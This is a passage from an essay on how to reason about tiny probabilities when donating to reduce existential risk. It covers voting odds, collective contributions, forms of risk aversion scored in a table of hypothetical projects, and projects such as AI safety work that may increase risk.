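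These examples show that a precaution can be sensible even when it has only a small chance of making a difference. They are weaker evidence about existential risk, because airlines operate millions of flights and can check whether a procedure works. A reader of Lewis's essay suggested that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the number. If good astronomical data showed that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would accept that figure, but he would distrust a larger probability that someone had more or less made up. Lewis prefers to adjust the number. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that a project's whole theory is mistaken should lower a one-in-a-million estimate to one in 10 million, then use that figure like any other.

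Any fixed threshold also gives different answers depending on how people divide up an action. By Lewis's rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who did this every day for eighty years would have about a 20% chance of being seriously injured. Similarly, a single gift of $100 million that removes one basis point of risk would just meet Buffon's threshold, but a thousand gifts of $100,000 to the same project would each fall below it.

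Whether a donation looks like a Pascal's mugging can also depend on the assumed cost of reducing risk. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe a donor whose $1,000 has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. If it costs $100 million to reduce extinction risk by one basis point, the chance would be one in a billion, a quadrillion times as high.

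### When contributions add up

Voting is the usual example of a small chance worth taking. In an election with ten million voters, Lewis puts the chance that one vote decides the result between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, depending on how close the race is. If a win for the better party would be worth $1,000 to each of ten million people, the expected value of one vote, added up across all of them, is between $1,000 and $10,000.

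These odds depend on how uncertain the result is. If a party's share of the vote could be anything from 0% to 100%, an exact tie is one of about ten million equally likely totals. If pollsters narrow the range to between 45% and 55%, there are only about a million possible totals, so a tie is ten times as likely. But if they know that the party will get between 52% and 56%, one more vote cannot change who wins.

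The same is true of other efforts that succeed only above a threshold. Suppose an international agreement would remove ten basis points of risk if enough countries joined. If the number required is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, each country that joins reduces the risk by a tenth of a basis point on average. If everyone knows that the agreement needs sixty countries and only forty will join, the fortieth doesn't reduce the risk at all. Contributions to research on a problem of unknown difficulty are more like votes in an unpredictable election.

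Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that small probabilities shouldn't be ignored, because contributions add up. In one example, an asteroid is approaching and people have many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. A rule that ignores small chances rejects every launch, even if launching them all would almost certainly work. Kosonen suggests asking whether the group, rather than each member, has a reasonable chance of making a difference.

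However, an individual can't use the group's chance of success in place of their own chance of making a difference. Suppose each defence has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Five thousand launches have a 99.3% chance of stopping it, an average of about 0.02 percentage points per launch. But the first launch adds 0.1 points, and the last adds only about 0.0007. Someone deciding whether to pay for the last launch should use the smaller figure. A reader of Kosonen's argument objected on similar grounds that people who care only about consequences should compare the options they have, which usually don't include what everyone else does.

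The objection doesn't rescue the rule of ignoring small chances. Under ordinary expected-value reasoning, each launch is worth making if its own expected benefit justifies its cost, so there is no need to consider the group. Reducing existential risk can still compare poorly with other uses of the money. Kosonen's deliberately cautious estimate is that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. A proportional share for $10,000 is 1 in 10 billion, which saves an expected 0.8 lives among the eight billion people alive today. She estimates that the same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, would save 2.5 lives. On these figures, the donation to AI safety does more good only if future people count too.

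### How close people are to decisions

Thornley thinks individuals have a high enough chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. He points out that most of his readers are within about four personal connections of presidents and the heads of AI companies. One reader added that policymakers are fairly easy to reach, and that a single conversation with one does more than almost any other kind of work.

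Someone only a few acquaintances away from a leader may still have little influence. Suppose each person in the chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, and that persuading the leader would lower the risk by one percentage point. With four steps, the chance of reaching the leader is 1 in 10,000, and the expected reduction is 0.01 basis points. An adviser who speaks to the leader directly has a 10% chance, so the expected reduction is ten basis points, a thousand times as much. Millions of other people are also four steps away, many with opposing requests. So the argument works well for the adviser and much less well for most of Thornley's readers. Their chances may be far better than Pascal's, but that alone is a weak reason to choose a career.

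### Two kinds of risk aversion

Many people don't simply maximise expected value. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023) describes a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The riskier option saves more people on average, 12 compared with 9.9, but many people would choose the safer one.

This preference can come from an aversion to having made no difference. Someone who wants to be confident of having personally achieved something has less reason to work on extinction risk, because humanity will probably survive or go extinct whatever one donor does. An aversion to the worst outcomes, by contrast, may give someone more reason to reduce that risk. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Greaves said that only the aversion to having made no difference makes work on extinction risk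 look like a bad idea.

In a companion report, Rethink Priorities applied several decision rules to hypothetical $100 million projects, counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The table compares two of these projects with the Against Malaria Foundation. The reliable project has a 90% chance of affecting existential risk, and a 90% chance that any effect is good. If it succeeds, it reduces the risk by 5 to 15 basis points per billion dollars. The long shot has a 20% chance of having an effect, and a 55% chance that any effect is good, but if it succeeds, it reduces the risk by 50 to 150 basis points per billion. After allowing for failure and harm, the two projects reduce the risk by almost the same amount on average, 7.2 and 6.9 basis points per billion.

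| Decision rule | Reliable project | Long shot | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Avoid making no difference or doing harm, with extra weight by rank | −1.2 | −2.7 | 1.3 |
| The same, with extra weight by the size of the harm | 2.0 | −2.7 | 1.2 |
| Value changes in probability, but lean towards pessimistic estimates | 2.8 | −2.6 | 1.2 |
| Avoid the worst states of the world | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

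Each score gives the benefit or loss per $1,000 as a power of ten. A score of 2 means a benefit of 100 units, and −2 means a loss of 100. The units differ between rules, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The second and third rows use a low level of aversion, the fourth uses the higher of two levels, and the last uses a moderate level.

Judged by expected value, the two projects are equally good, and about forty times as good as malaria nets. Under every rule concerned with making a difference, the long shot is worse than both nets and doing nothing. The reliable project is still better than nets under two of these rules, but it is harmful under the one that weights results by rank. If the aim is to avoid the worst states of the world, both projects are still better than nets, but only by about six times.

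A modest aversion is enough to change the ranking. Someone who maximises expected value would rather gamble on saving 1,000 people than save 10 for certain if the gamble has more than a 1% chance of success. In its main report, Rethink Priorities found that someone who required at least a 3% chance before taking that gamble, and who applied the rule that weights results by rank, would reject all the existential risk projects it considered. The inputs are mostly judgements, so the scores illustrate how the rules work and do not measure real charities.

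Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to making no difference conflicts with wanting the world to be better. Suppose a fair coin decides how good the world will be. If you do nothing, the world's value is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises it to 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Option B leaves it at 10 on heads but raises it to 22 on tails. A always adds 10, while B adds either nothing or 22, so someone who is strongly averse to making no difference picks A. But B gives the world an even chance of 10 or 22, which is better than the even chance of 10 or 20 under A.

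The preference can also make a group of donors do worse. In another of their examples, two people each choose between saving two lives for certain, with a small harmful side effect, and a gamble that saves either four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one of them succeeds. The pair therefore saves four lives whether both choose the certain option or both gamble, but gambling avoids the two harmful side effects. Each may still choose the certain option to avoid being the one who saved nobody. A funder with many projects has less reason to do this than a person who wants their own career to have mattered, which Greaves and colleagues do not call a wrong thing to want.

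### Efforts that may increase the risk

If a project can also do harm, its expected effect is the chance that it helps times the size of the benefit, minus the chance that it harms times the size of the damage. Suppose a $1 million project has a 3% chance of lowering existential risk by one basis point and a 2% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 basis points, so the project costs $100 million per basis point. An evaluator who ignored the harm would put the cost at about $33 million per basis point.

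Small errors in the estimates matter much more when possible harm has to be subtracted from the expected benefit. If the chance of harm is 2.9% instead of 2%, the expected reduction in risk falls by 90%. If it is 4%, the project is expected to increase the risk. Lowering the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, for example by asking outside experts to review the plan, would double the project's value.

Work on AI safety may already have caused harm of this kind. NunoSempere writes that the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear reasoning and the dangers of AI, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Whether this made the world more dangerous is disputed, and the community's involvement alone doesn't show that it did. Other people might have founded similar companies at about the same time, and these companies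 also do safety research. Estimating the harm would require judging how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the community, and how much danger the lost time adds.

Even a modest probability that the claim is true could cancel out the community's achievements. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, its work reduced the risk by 50 basis points. A 10% chance that it also raised the risk by five percentage points would add 50 basis points in expectation, so the expected net effect would be zero.

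NunoSempere suggests three ways for donors to deal with the possibility of harm. They can fund only research that seems safe, such as interpretability, which studies how AI systems work internally. They can accept some chance of doing harm and include it in their calculation. Or they can decide that AI already gets so much attention that a little more will make no difference. The last argument is reasonable for publicity, but it doesn't cover other ways of causing harm, such as safety research that also makes AI systems more capable.

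Aversion to making no difference is a poor guide here, because almost any action might do harm. *Better difference-making views* points out that even accidental side effects count against acting. An action might indirectly cause a tornado in one place and prevent an equally likely one elsewhere. The two cancel in expected value, but someone who gives extra weight to harm they cause would rather do nothing. Applied consistently, this aversion might therefore count against malaria nets as well. Rethink Priorities avoids this result in its figures partly by assuming that nets have little potential for harm.

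A project can do more good or more harm when the risk it affects is large. One that might raise or lower a risk by 1% of its size could change it by ten basis points if the risk is 10%, but by only a tenth of a basis point if it is 0.1%. However, the size of the risk limits only the benefit. A 10% risk can fall by at most ten percentage points, while it can rise by up to ninety. This imbalance is greatest for small risks. As Thorstad noted, someone could use the technology for deflecting asteroids to direct one at Earth. By Ord's estimate of the risk from asteroids and comets, even a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe caused in this way would cancel the entire benefit of eliminating that risk.
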